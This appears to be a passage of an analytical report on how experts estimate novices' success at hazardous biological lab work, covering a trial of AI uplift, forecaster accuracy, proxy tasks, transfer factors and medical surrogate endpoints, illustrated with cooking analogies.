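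Everyone's predictions were less accurate for the AI group. The 95% confidence interval for that group's underlying success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. Forecasters had to judge both the novices and the AI models, and for most of them, misjudging the models seems to have caused more of the error. Many may have expected mid-2025 models to give better advice than they did. Hong and colleagues note that social science forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions.

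The virologists seem to have predicted AI's effect better than the superforecasters did. Their median forecasts were 30% success without AI and 40% with it, which implies that AI would raise success by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The observed success rate was slightly lower with AI. This comparison is rough because different people may have given the median answers to the two questions. Still, the virologists seem to have erred mainly in estimating what beginners could do unaided, which is what most difficulty elicitations are about.

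### How firm is the ranking?

The order of the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and obtained p-values of 0.179 for the internet-only forecasts and 0.065 for the AI forecasts. When they compared the superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.727 and 0.239. All four are above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

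The figure of 0.727 is surprisingly high for a comparison between medians of 8.2% and 20%. This is probably because the researchers used t-tests, which compare means. A few superforecasters with very high forecasts could bring the two means close together while leaving the medians far apart. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether the typical superforecaster differed from the typical expert.

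Parry and colleagues also drew many new samples at random from the actual forecasters (a bootstrap) to check how often the pattern recurred. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of participants, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. They take this as a sign that the order is robust, but also caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The caution seems more justified, since the order changed in up to a quarter of the samples.

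Another result supports the virologists' low ranking. Parry and colleagues scored every forecaster on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the best 15. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy had been unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologists among the best 15 would have been about 1.5%. The real evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the choice of 15 was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues say, and the calculation tests a pattern that had already been noticed in the results. It is fairly likely that virologists as a group were less accurate here, but much less clear whether superforecasters are better than biosecurity experts.

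Even a real difference in accuracy might not reflect better judgment. The true rates for the core sequence were low, so anyone pessimistic about beginners would have scored well on the main questions without knowing anything about laboratories. A pessimist would have been wrong about micropipetting, which 78% of the internet-only group completed. The 12 questions probably included the separate tasks, and if they did, the superforecasters' success on them is harder to explain by pessimism alone. But all 12 questions concerned the same participants, laboratory and eight-week period. A second trial in which novices did surprisingly well would be a better test, because it would separate good judges from people who always give low numbers.

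### The trial team's own assumptions

The trial's designers had written the tasks, consulted experts and run pilots, so they had more information than any outside forecaster. Yet they assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, almost the same as the median expert's forecasts of 20% and 40%. Unless the forecasters had seen the designers' figures, the two groups independently made nearly the same error, which suggests that it was widespread in the field.

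The method behind the 18.8% shows where it went wrong. Hong and colleagues started with a success rate for each core task in the internet-only group: 53% for cell culture, and 58.5% and 42% for the other two. They expected a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and success at the task with the 42% rate. For two tasks with success rates a and b and correlation ρ, the chance of completing both is:

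P(both) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a = 0.53, b = 0.42 and ρ = 0.4, this is about 0.32. Multiplying by 0.585 for the remaining task gives 18.8%.

The assumption for cell culture was very accurate, since 55.3% of novices succeeded. For the other two tasks, the planners assumed success rates of 58.5% and 42%, but the observed rates were 18% and 12%, so the assumed odds were too high by factors of about 6.2 and 5.4. The combined estimate for all three tasks was too high by a factor of only 3.3, because the planners had also underestimated how often the same people would succeed at everything, which partly offset these errors. With the true rate for each task, the same calculation would have predicted that about 2% would complete all three, which is too low.

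Two errors had partly cancelled. Judging experts on a combined outcome alone can therefore mislead, because an expert can come close to the right total while understanding the parts poorly. The result also complicates the common advice to break a hard question into easier ones, since the separate estimates were less accurate than the total and combining them required a correlation that nobody had measured.

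The overestimate led to a trial that was too small. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% power. At the success rates they found, a trial of that size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual approximation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take roughly 350 people in each group. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies or longer trials. They also state that some of the tasks were simpler than their real-world counterparts. An advisory board authorised publication of the results.

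### The opposite error on cell culture

According to Hong and colleagues, cell culture was the task on which novices did much better than anticipated. This is hard to reconcile with the planning figure of 53%, which was only slightly below the observed rate. Perhaps the planners' pilots had already corrected an expectation that most specialists still held. In any case, the evidence that experts underestimated novices on this task is only a remark made afterwards about what people had believed. It is weaker than the evidence for the overestimates, which people recorded as numbers before the results were known.

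The planners' figures alone show that errors vary by task. Dividing their odds by six would have roughly corrected their estimates for two of the three core tasks, but it would have put success at the third, cell culture, at 16%, when the actual rate was 55%. A correction learned from one task can therefore make the estimate for another much worse. Pilots didn't solve the problem either. Even with them, the planners' estimate was excellent for one task and very poor for the other two.

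### The error that exists before any limit

The error budget used an invented figure of 0.8 in log-odds for the expert error on the proxy, and these results provide measured values. For the internet-only group, the median forecast was too high by 0.2 among superforecasters, 0.7 among all forecasters, 1.3 among experts and 1.8 among virologists. The invented figure is within this range, but we cannot tell from a single trial how much the error varies between tasks. All four medians were too high, so a larger panel of the same kind would not have removed the error.

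A safety limit reduces a panel's accuracy more when the panel's initial error is small. Suppose that a limit adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. For a panel as wrong as the virologists were, the typical factor by which the odds are off rises from 6.1 to about 6.5. For a panel as accurate as the superforecasters, it rises from 1.2 to about 1.7. Organisers who want to know how much a limit reduces accuracy therefore need to test it on the kind of people they intend to ask. The choice of those people may matter more than the limit itself. On this one question, the superforecasters' 8% and the virologists' 30% differed by a factor of nearly five in the odds.

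## How far does a result on a harmless task carry over to a hazardous one?

Someone who knew exactly how many novices complete a harmless proxy task would still have to judge what success rate to expect on the hazardous target task. A *transfer factor* expresses this judgement as the success rate on the target task divided by the rate on the proxy. Nobody seems to have published a measured transfer factor for a hazardous biological procedure, and measuring one would require running the trial that the proxy is meant to avoid.

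### What an uncertain transfer factor does to an estimate

Suppose that 6% of novices complete a proxy task, and that an assessor believes the transfer factor lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The limits for the target task are then:

Lower limit = 6% × 0.1 = 0.6%

Upper limit = 6% × 0.8 = 4.8%

The values 0.1 and 0.8 are invented, but an informed person could easily believe either, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of eight. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the calculation already treats the 6% as exact. If the 6% came from a trial as small as the one by Hong and colleagues, chance would widen the range to roughly 0.5% to 6%.

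Ignoring the transfer factor causes more error than being unsure of it. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.8 is about 0.28, which gives a success rate of 1.7% on the target task. If that were the true rate, using the unadjusted 6% would overstate the odds by a factor of 3.7. The adjustment removes this bias, and if the assessor is 90% sure that the factor lies between 0.1 and 0.8, the remaining transfer error has a standard deviation of about 0.65 in log-odds.

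The error budget used an invented figure of 1.0 for transfer error. With the other invented figures unchanged, the odds are now typically off by a factor of 2.9 if the assessor makes the adjustment and 5.4 if not. Even a rough adjustment is therefore worth making if the range behind it is about right, but that range is hard to justify.

### What a fair substitute has to match

Appearance is a poor guide for organisers choosing a harmless task to stand in for a hazardous one. Medical teachers have faced the same choice with simulators. They usually use the word *fidelity* for how closely a simulation reproduces the real thing. *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* describes a proposal to replace that term with two: *physical resemblance*, which is how much the simulator looks and feels like the real thing, and *functional task alignment*, which is how closely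 its demands on the user match those of the real task.

*Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* reports that teachers use chicken breast to train doctors to guide a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound. The meat looks nothing like a patient, but it has the physical properties that matter for this skill. It would be useless for teaching a doctor to calm a frightened patient. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* draws the general conclusion that a simulation is high-fidelity only in relation to a particular question.

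A difficulty elicitation estimates how many novices would succeed, so the proxy should match the target in whatever determines a novice's chances. The main features, none of which is specific to one subject, are the number of stages, the delay before a mistake shows, the manual skill required, the quality of public instructions and the need for troubleshooting.

Suppose the cookery school wants to know how many beginners could make a good hard cheese but cannot test this directly. Beer is a better proxy than yoghurt because it matches hard cheese more closely on most of the features that matter. Yoghurt is the more obvious choice because, like cheese, it starts with milk and a bacterial culture.

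| Feature | Hard cheese (target) | Yoghurt | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Many | Few | Several |
| Delay before mistakes show | Months | One night | Weeks |
| Manual skill | Some | Very little | Some |
| Public instructions | Good | Good | Good |
| Troubleshooting | Often | Rarely | Often |

The number of stages and the delay matter more than they may seem to. Take a project with three stages, each of which lasts a week and works half of the time, and give a beginner eight weeks. The chance of success depends on how the stages fit together:

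- If the beginner can practise all three stages side by side, with ready-made ingredients for each, the chance of getting every stage right at least once is 99%.
- If each stage needs the product of the one before, but mistakes show at once and the beginner can repeat just the failed stage, the chance is 86%.
- If mistakes show only at the end, the beginner has time for two complete attempts, and the chance is 23%.

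The beginner is equally skilled in all three cases, so a proxy with the right number of stages but quick feedback could overstate success several-fold.

Feedback matters all the more because novices are bad at noticing their own mistakes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, answers that participants gave with 100% confidence scored only about 0.35 on average without LLMs and 0.45 with them. People can try again if a task shows them that they are wrong, but otherwise they may carry on confidently with a mistake they made in the first week.

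Differences in public instructions are easy to overlook because the instructions are not part of the task itself. Participants in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than anything else, so a proxy with hundreds of good videos would be a poor substitute for a procedure that nobody has filmed, even if both required the same movements.

The trial also shows that results may carry over poorly between tasks that share a subject. The same people attempted three core tasks in the same laboratory during the same eight weeks, and the internet-only success rates were about 55%, 18% and 12%. Using the easiest task as a proxy for either of the others would have overestimated the odds of success by a factor of between five and ten, an error of about 1.7 or 2.2 in log-odds. Part of the gap arose because participants could start one task only after succeeding at another. Even so, the invented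 figure of 1.0 for transfer error looks too low for a proxy that matches the target only in topic.

### Can a formula choose the proxy?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to compare tasks. Experts would rate every task on the same list of features, and a formula would turn the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on other harmless tasks with similar ratings. They would apply a proxy's result to a hazardous task only after the proxy had passed this check.

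The most useful part of this proposal is measuring how well results carry over from one harmless task to another. If researchers measured the same group's success rates on 20 pairs of harmless tasks, they would know the standard deviation of transfer error across such pairs to within about 16%. They could also see whether it shrinks as the tasks become more alike. The final step, from a harmless task to a hazardous one, would still be a guess, because no harmless pair includes a task that people must carry out in secret or that could kill them, but it would be the only step without data.

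Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the details need more work. Six of the 18 features in their example list record subject knowledge, such as chemistry or programming, but none directly records manual skill. In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. But the same formula and illustrative numbers give a proxy with a score of zero a 68% chance, so for now the formula hardly separates good proxies from bad ones. Real data would have to replace those numbers before anyone used the formula.

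The suggested threshold for accepting a proxy is also low. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in one place that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, and in another that a correlation of 0.25 is enough. A correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. A proxy could meet either standard even if its success rates were all ten times too high, because multiplying every number by ten doesn't change a correlation.

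### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have a lot of experience with this problem because they use *surrogate endpoints*, which are outcomes that arrive sooner or cost less to measure than the ones they care about. For example, they may record whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting years to see how long patients live. A benign proxy task serves a similar purpose in biosecurity.

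Surrogates can fail badly, as they did when doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two drugs that suppress these heartbeats, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months of follow-up, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

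*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains how a surrogate can mislead even when it predicts individual patients' outcomes well. It distinguishes *individual-level* association, where patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the final outcome, from *trial-level* association, where treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome by a predictable amount.

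In one analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery went on to have relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across trials, how much a treatment increased the share of such patients barely predicted how much it reduced those events. The first effect explained only 3% of the variation in the second (a trial-level R² of 0.03).

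One reason two measures of patients' health can correlate is that some patients have a milder disease and do well on both, whatever the treatment. Similarly, careful and persistent novices will tend to succeed at both harmless and hazardous tasks, so success at one will correlate with success at the other. That correlation doesn't show that something that helps novices with one task will help them with the other.

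For example, suppose that 50% of beginners can bake a good loaf by hand, 10% can make good croissants, and nearly everyone who can make the croissants can also bake the loaf. Success with bread then helps predict who will succeed with croissants. If everyone is given a bread machine, success with bread rises to 90%, but success with croissants stays at 10% because the machine can't fold butter into dough. Success with croissants could even fall if using the machine means beginners get less practice with dough.

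That reversal can occur even when the correlation is perfect. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a surrogate can indicate the wrong direction of effect if the true outcome rises in a straight line with the surrogate within each group, but more steeply in one group than in the other. Its example is hormone therapy after the menopause, which lowers cholesterol. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, yet a randomised trial found that the therapy increased heart problems.

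A proxy task used to estimate difficulty has to meet a stricter standard than a surrogate outcome in medicine. Medical researchers usually want to know whether a change in one outcome predicts a change in another. Risk assessors also need to estimate the actual success rate on the hazardous task. Suppose that 100 novices attempt two tasks and rank in the same order on both, but 50 pass the first and only five pass the second. The first task predicts the ranking on the second perfectly, even though its success rate is ten times as high.

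Good surrogates do exist. In eight trials of a treatment for one type of early breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the treatment's effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. Buyse and colleagues estimate that using this surrogate could halve the time before researchers can analyse a trial. Researchers could trust it because the trials had measured both outcomes, but nobody can collect such data for a hazardous procedure.

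Even a good surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease worsened was once an excellent guide to survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of treatments available after the disease has worsened. AI models could make proxy tasks less reliable in a similar way. If newer models help much more with planning than with handling materials, the transfer factor for a task that is mostly planning will change with each generation, and a value from 2025 could be misleading in 2027.

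Health agencies grade the evidence for surrogate endpoints, and the same grades would suit proxy tasks. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels, from weakest to strongest: biological plausibility, an association within individuals, and an association between treatment effects across randomised trials. Proxies for hazardous laboratory work have only plausibility, because nobody has given the same people both a proxy task and the hazardous one.

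Medicine often falls short of its own standard for surrogates. Emory University reports that Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates that the US drug regulator lists for trials in chronic diseases, and found no published meta-analysis of the link between treatment effects and patients' outcomes for 22 of them. A weakly supported proxy may still be better than no data, but assessors should give a wide range for any estimate based on it.

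### What surgical simulators suggest about manual skill

Surgical training is a closer comparison for hands-on work than drug trials, which offer little evidence about it. Trainees practise on simulators, and researchers can then watch them perform a real operation. In *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate* (2015), Steigerwald, Park and colleagues tested 14 first-year surgical trainees on a box trainer and a virtual-reality simulator, then had each remove a gallbladder from a live pig through small incisions. The trainees' overall scores on the box trainer were not associated with the quality of their operations.

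This is weak evidence because the study had only 14 people. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would miss it more than half the time. *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy*, a systematic review, also cites a study in which simulator scores had only a limited correlation with performance in real robotic operations.

These results are a reason for caution about manual skill in particular. The simulators were built to resemble surgery, and the trainees carried the same training and instruments from one to the other. A proxy for a hazardous laboratory task would usually match it much less closely. However, the surgical studies tested whether a simulator can rank individuals, which is hard when all of them are beginners with similar scores. Predicting a whole group's success rate might be easier, but these studies did not test that.

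### How the set-up changes the difficulty

Two versions of the same task can differ greatly in difficulty, as in *LLM Novice Uplift*, a computer-based study of novices that covered eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from backgrounds such as philosophy and English alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Overall, LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

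This advantage disappeared on one long virology test, where the average score was 0.534 with LLMs and 0.582 without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that this was because the organisers had given everyone who took the test a published paper. Participants only had to understand that paper, rather than find the right source among thousands, and LLMs apparently helped much less with understanding it than they would have with the search.

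This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by running the task without the paper. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, some models refused to help, and the models did not receive the paper. Participants from the same programming group did far better with LLMs on another long test (0.778 compared with 0.167), so the lost advantage probably had more to do with the test than with the people. An assessor who saw only one of these two results would have reached a very different view of what LLMs can do for novices, depending on which one it was.

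The set-up also affects the study's finding that novices with LLMs beat experts on several tests. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs. More time might have changed the ranking.

Computer-based tasks are themselves a proxy for laboratory work, and two results from models of the same period allow a rough check on how well the effect carried over. LLMs more than tripled novices' accuracy on the computer-based tasks, but the laboratory trial found no significant difference, and its confidence interval excluded a tripling. The participants and tasks differed, so the results can't be used to calculate an exact transfer factor, but they are one case in which a large effect on a convenient proxy did not appear in the laboratory.

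#### Materials, separate tasks and secrecy

Hong and colleagues supplied the materials, split up the work and simplified some tasks, all of which almost certainly raised the success rate. They warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or finished a complete project alone.

The three-stage project shows how much splitting alone could matter. Practising the stages side by side gave a 99% chance of success, compared with 86% or 23% when each stage depended on the one before. The gap would be smaller with fewer stages, more reliable stages or more time. An organiser could measure the effect by randomly assigning novices to do a harmless project either in separate parts or from start to finish. Without such a test, experts have to guess its size from general experience of long projects.

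Secrecy and fear are harder to reproduce. A volunteer in a supervised laboratory has permission to be there, doesn't need to hide failed attempts, and has no reason to feel guilty. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* says that a training simulation may need to produce the right emotions, such as stress, as well as the right movements. Fear of discovery probably lowers a novice's chances, though it might also make some people more careful. The cookery school could test a mild version by asking half of its beginners to make their croissants without anyone at home finding out, and deducting money from their payment if someone did. This would help measure the effect of inconvenience but would reveal very little about the effect of fearing prison.

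Other differences push the transfer factor up. Trial participants work for an hourly wage over a fixed number of weeks, while a person with a strong motive might continue for much longer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that research on ordinary uses of AI usually measures the average improvement among typical users, while safety assessments focus on the worst case among determined ones. With enough extra time and motivation, the transfer factor could exceed 1, which is outside the range in the worked example.

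I think a factor below 1 is more likely than not when the trial supplies materials and splits up the work, but no one knows how large the reduction is.

Better-run trials will not settle how far a result carries over. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that an experiment on AI models that uses a proxy outcome can have sound statistics and still measure the wrong thing. It also gives an example in which researchers know the direction of the error. To find out how much of its training data a model leaks, they often add the data in a short extra round of training instead of training the model again from scratch. This tends to overstate the leak, so they can treat the result as an upper limit. Assessors could treat the result of a novice trial as an upper limit only if they were confident that the extra time and motivation of someone attempting the hazardous task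 would not outweigh everything that the trial had made easier.

### What forecasters believe about transfer

Nobody has measured transfer to a hazardous procedure, so assessors rely on opinion. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how success in the laboratory trial relates to success at a complete hazardous procedure over several months. Most thought the two were strongly correlated. But a strong correlation does not determine the transfer factor, which could still be 0.1 or 0.8, for example.

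The forecasters saw a weaker link with the risk of a large outbreak. They considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

These figures and the 1.3% that the forecasters gave for a success rate of 50% lie almost on a straight line. Each additional percentage point of success in the trial adds about 0.02 percentage points to the outbreak risk, and extending the line back to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that the forecasters attributed about two-thirds of the 0.3% to causes unrelated to novices' success in the trial, such as laboratory accidents and trained attackers. The straight line also suggests that they expected a fixed share of any extra success to carry over. This is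 only a rough interpretation, because medians of different questions may not reflect any one person's reasoning.

An earlier survey offers a hint about the size of that share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a hazardous procedure. The later panel gave almost the same figure, 1.3%, for success at the harmless tasks. Both panels had started from 0.3%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that success at the harmless tasks is nearly equivalent to success at the hazardous one, with a transfer factor close to 1.

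That seems too high, given everything the trial made easier. The two panels contained different people and answered differently worded questions, so the match may be a coincidence, or the forecasters may not have thought much about transfer. Their views would have been clearer if they had been given a success rate on harmless tasks and asked for the success rate on the hazardous one. Instead, they were asked about outbreaks, which also depend on attackers' motives, their numbers and the spread of disease.

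The forecasters' reactions to the real results are also hard to interpret. After learning that novices had done worse than most of them expected, 26 of the 65 who answered the second survey lowered their forecast of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Someone who made no change may have doubted that the trial was good evidence about hazardous work, or may have predicted its results correctly. The forecasters lowered their forecasts of novices' success at the hazardous procedure notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. That would make sense if they expected the trial results to carry over to the procedure but saw many other obstacles between the procedure and an outbreak.

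All of these figures are opinions that cannot be checked against an outcome. The organisers of the harmless trial could count the successes and see that virologists had overestimated novices, but there is no comparable way to tell whether the right transfer factor was 0.1 or 0.8. Forecasters who predicted the trial well may deserve somewhat more trust, although their success does not show that they can judge how far its result carries over to a hazardous task.

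### Comparing the tasks without publishing the comparison

The best way to estimate a transfer factor would be to have specialists compare the two tasks stage by stage and judge how each difference affects a novice. But that comparison would itself be an information hazard, because explaining why a proxy is too easy means describing what the hazardous task requires that the proxy does not.

Suppose a panel at the cookery school put the transfer factor from beer to hard cheese at 0.3. A beginner would learn from this only that cheese is quite a lot harder. If the school also published the separate factors behind that figure, 0.9 for each of three differences and 0.41 for a fourth, the beginner would know which difference to work on, just as with the table of croissant steps. But other cheesemakers would need those same details to check and correct the estimate.

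Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing similarity scores so that researchers can place new proxies on a common scale and combine results from separate studies. This is an excellent idea for harmless tasks, but it raises the same problem for hazardous ones. The features in their example list include the expertise and materials a task requires and how easily others would detect it, so a public table of such ratings for many hazardous tasks would let a reader sort them by how attractive they were.

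*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study using a complex but common laboratory procedure, argues that future studies should focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance. This would make it easier to judge how far a result carries over to a hazardous task. If LLMs help mainly by finding sources, for instance, they will help less when people already have the sources, as may have happened in the virology test. But this research has a similar drawback, because an account of exactly what stops novices and what gets them past it is more useful to a malicious reader than a success rate.

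A reasonable compromise is to publish everything about the harmless task and very little about the hazardous one. Organisers could release the proxy task, its success rate, its ratings on the general features and the results of any tests between pairs of harmless tasks. A few people with access to the details could then compare the proxy with the target and publish a single overall adjustment with a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8, without giving their reasons.

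The range should be wide enough to reflect how little evidence supports it. Outsiders could check whether it was at least as wide as the variation in transfer between harmless tasks, which the 20 pairs would have measured. If a group claimed to know the hazardous transfer factor to within 20% when transfer between harmless tasks routinely varied fivefold, readers would have good reason to doubt it. But they could not check the midpoint, because an estimate that overlooked an important difference between the tasks would look just as sound as a correct one, and the people best placed to spot the omission might never see the comparison.

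## What is lost when questions and answers are made less specific?

Publishing a single adjustment without the reasons behind it is one form of coarse-graining, or making information less specific. Organisers can also coarsen the question, by asking about a whole procedure instead of its steps or a class of tasks instead of a named one, or coarsen the answer scale, by offering bands such as 0–5% instead of letting experts write any number. A coarse question limits what anyone who sees the questionnaire can learn, including the experts, while bands and summary results limit only what people can learn from the answers.

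How much accuracy is lost depends more on which details organisers remove than on how many. Removing the steps of a hazardous procedure probably reduces accuracy only a little and may even improve it. But leaving out how long the novice keeps trying can change the answer almost ninefold, even though stating it reveals almost nothing.

### Asking about a whole procedure instead of its steps

It seems natural that experts would judge a long procedure better if they considered it piece by piece. Psychologists have studied a related idea called *unpacking*, which means listing the cases that a description of an event covers. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people judge an event more likely when its description is unpacked, and less likely when the description of the alternative is unpacked. For example, "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" tends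 to seem more likely than "death from natural causes", although they are the same event.

A novice can fail in many ways, so unpacking failure should make experts more pessimistic. Suppose the cookery school asks how likely a beginner's croissants are to fail "because the butter melts, the dough does not rise, the pastry burns or something else goes wrong". The theory predicts a higher answer than if the school just asked how likely they are to fail. Experts were too optimistic about the novice laboratory trial, so some extra pessimism would have helped there. But a list can change an estimate without making it more accurate. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, describes how the judged probability depends on which of the competing possibilities the question spells out, so a school that listed ways of succeeding could make the same bakers more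 optimistic.

Later experiments did not always find the effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples made no difference to the estimate, while listing atypical ones lowered it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also found no support for the original prediction. A likely explanation, given in *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, is that people may consider the listed examples instead of the ones that would have come to mind. For example, a baker who reads a list of freak accidents may forget about a common problem such as melted butter.

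A list of ways to fail therefore seems most useful when it contains common causes of failure that experts would otherwise overlook. For a hazardous task, such a list would be among the worst things organisers could print. They could instead ask each expert to write one privately, use it while estimating and then destroy it. No published study seems to have tested whether this works as well as a printed list, but the cookery school could test it in an afternoon.

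#### Fourteen steps with a 3% error rate

Organisers can also ask for a success rate at each step and multiply the answers. If a procedure has 14 steps and a person has a 3% chance of ruining each one, the chance of completing it is:

P(success) = (1 − 0.03)¹⁴ ≈ 65%

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) uses this calculation as a rough check on experts' opinions, with an error rate borrowed from surgery. Righetti warns that the result is too low because the calculation treats the steps as independent. A surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably a good surgeon, and so has a better than average chance of succeeding at the eleventh.

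The size of this bias depends on how hard the steps are. The table compares the case where steps are independent with two invented groups in which half the people are more skilled than the other half at every step.

| Average error per step | Error rates of the two halves | Success if steps are independent | Success if skill persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% and 5% | 65% | 68% |
| 20% | 5% and 35% | 4% | 25% |

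When the average error rate is 3%, skill that persists from step to step has little effect on the success rate. When the average is 20%, which is closer to a beginner's, it raises the success rate more than fivefold, and nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. Someone who has completed ten steps has a 98% chance of belonging to that half, so their expected error rate at the eleventh step is about 6% rather than 20%. In the novice trial, too, several times more people completed all three core tasks than would be expected if success on each task were independent.

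Organisers can avoid this bias by asking for conditional rates, such as the share of people completing the first stage who also complete the second. Righetti did this after reviewers pointed out that someone capable enough to succeed in the lab would also be better than average at overcoming practical obstacles outside it. The adjustment would be unnecessary if lab success were mostly luck.

#### How finely to split

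The answer also depends on how many steps the organisers count. A procedure with 14 steps could also be counted as 70 smaller actions. The error rate per action would then have to be about 0.6% to give the same 65%. If an expert still assumed an error rate of 3%, the implied success rate would be 12%. Righetti's checks for non-experts varied even more, with success rates from almost zero to 85%. They combined beginners' error rates in activities such as pipetting, gliding and ultrasound scanning with counts of 14, 100 or 1,000 steps. Righetti treats these estimates as highly uncertain.

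Small misjudgements add up too. If each of 14 steps has an 80% chance of success and experts put it at 88%, they will overestimate the chance of completing all of them by a factor of 3.8. Errors that differ randomly from step to step partly cancel, but their combined size still grows with the square root of the number of steps. Splitting a procedure into 14 steps is therefore worthwhile only if experts can judge each step nearly four times as accurately as the whole procedure. With three stages, they would need to be only about 1.7 times as accurate.

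Splitting a task into a few large stages can therefore help if experts know the stages much better than the whole and give conditional rates. Splitting it into many small steps is hard to justify on accuracy alone, and is also the most dangerous version to write down, because the answers would form a table like the one for croissants.

### Asking about a class of tasks

Organisers who do not want to name a hazardous agent can ask about the group it belongs to. This puts accuracy at greater risk than leaving out the steps does, because a group may contain tasks of very different difficulty. Righetti notes that viruses vary greatly in how hard they are to make, and chose a single one so that the estimates would be about something specific.

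Suppose the cookery school asks how many beginners could make "a cheese". If 80% could make a soft fresh cheese and 5% a hard one, the odds of success differ by a factor of 76, yet either figure could be a correct answer. The results of Sloman and colleagues suggest that most experts would think of a typical cheese. A risk assessor may need to consider a different one. Someone who would be satisfied with any cheese will choose an easy one, so the rate for a typical cheese understates how many people could succeed.

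The school could reduce this error by stating which member it means, for instance "a cheese of about average difficulty" or "the easiest cheese that keeps for six months". It could also give general features of the task, such as the approximate number of stages and whether mistakes show early or late. An expert can learn a good deal about a beginner's chances from a few such features, but too many would identify the cheese, so the school should give only those that matter most for difficulty.

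### Two estimates of novices' success

Published estimates of how often novices would succeed at making a virus in the laboratory differ in how specific they are. For a 2024 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, 12 experts gave their answers in bands. According to Righetti, they put the chance at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. These bands match a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which the lowest band is 0–5%, a "remote chance".

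In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute allowed numerical answers and asked about different amounts of effort. Righetti combined the median answers into overall success rates of about 1% for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 11% for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

The 0–5% band for novices is too broad to show how closely the two sources agree. One source's 1% lies within the other's band, but so would 0.01% or 4%, which differ by a factor of 400. For skilled people, the estimates conflict, because the lower end of 55–75% is five times the survey's 11%. The panels may have had different people in mind, and the survey figure allows for people who give up early. But the conflict is visible only because the band for skilled people did not extend to zero and was narrow in proportion to its value. The panels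 might have disagreed just as much about novices, and the published answers would not show it.

A best guess with a range is more useful than a band, even if experts can't estimate the success rate any more precisely than the band does. Righetti's own estimate for science graduates, after weighing all the evidence, is 1% with a 90% range of 0.1% to 4%. That range is almost as wide as the 0–5% band, but it comes with a best guess and has a lower limit above zero. A reader can't tell whether an expert who ticked 0–5% was unsure about the whole band or confident in 0.2%.

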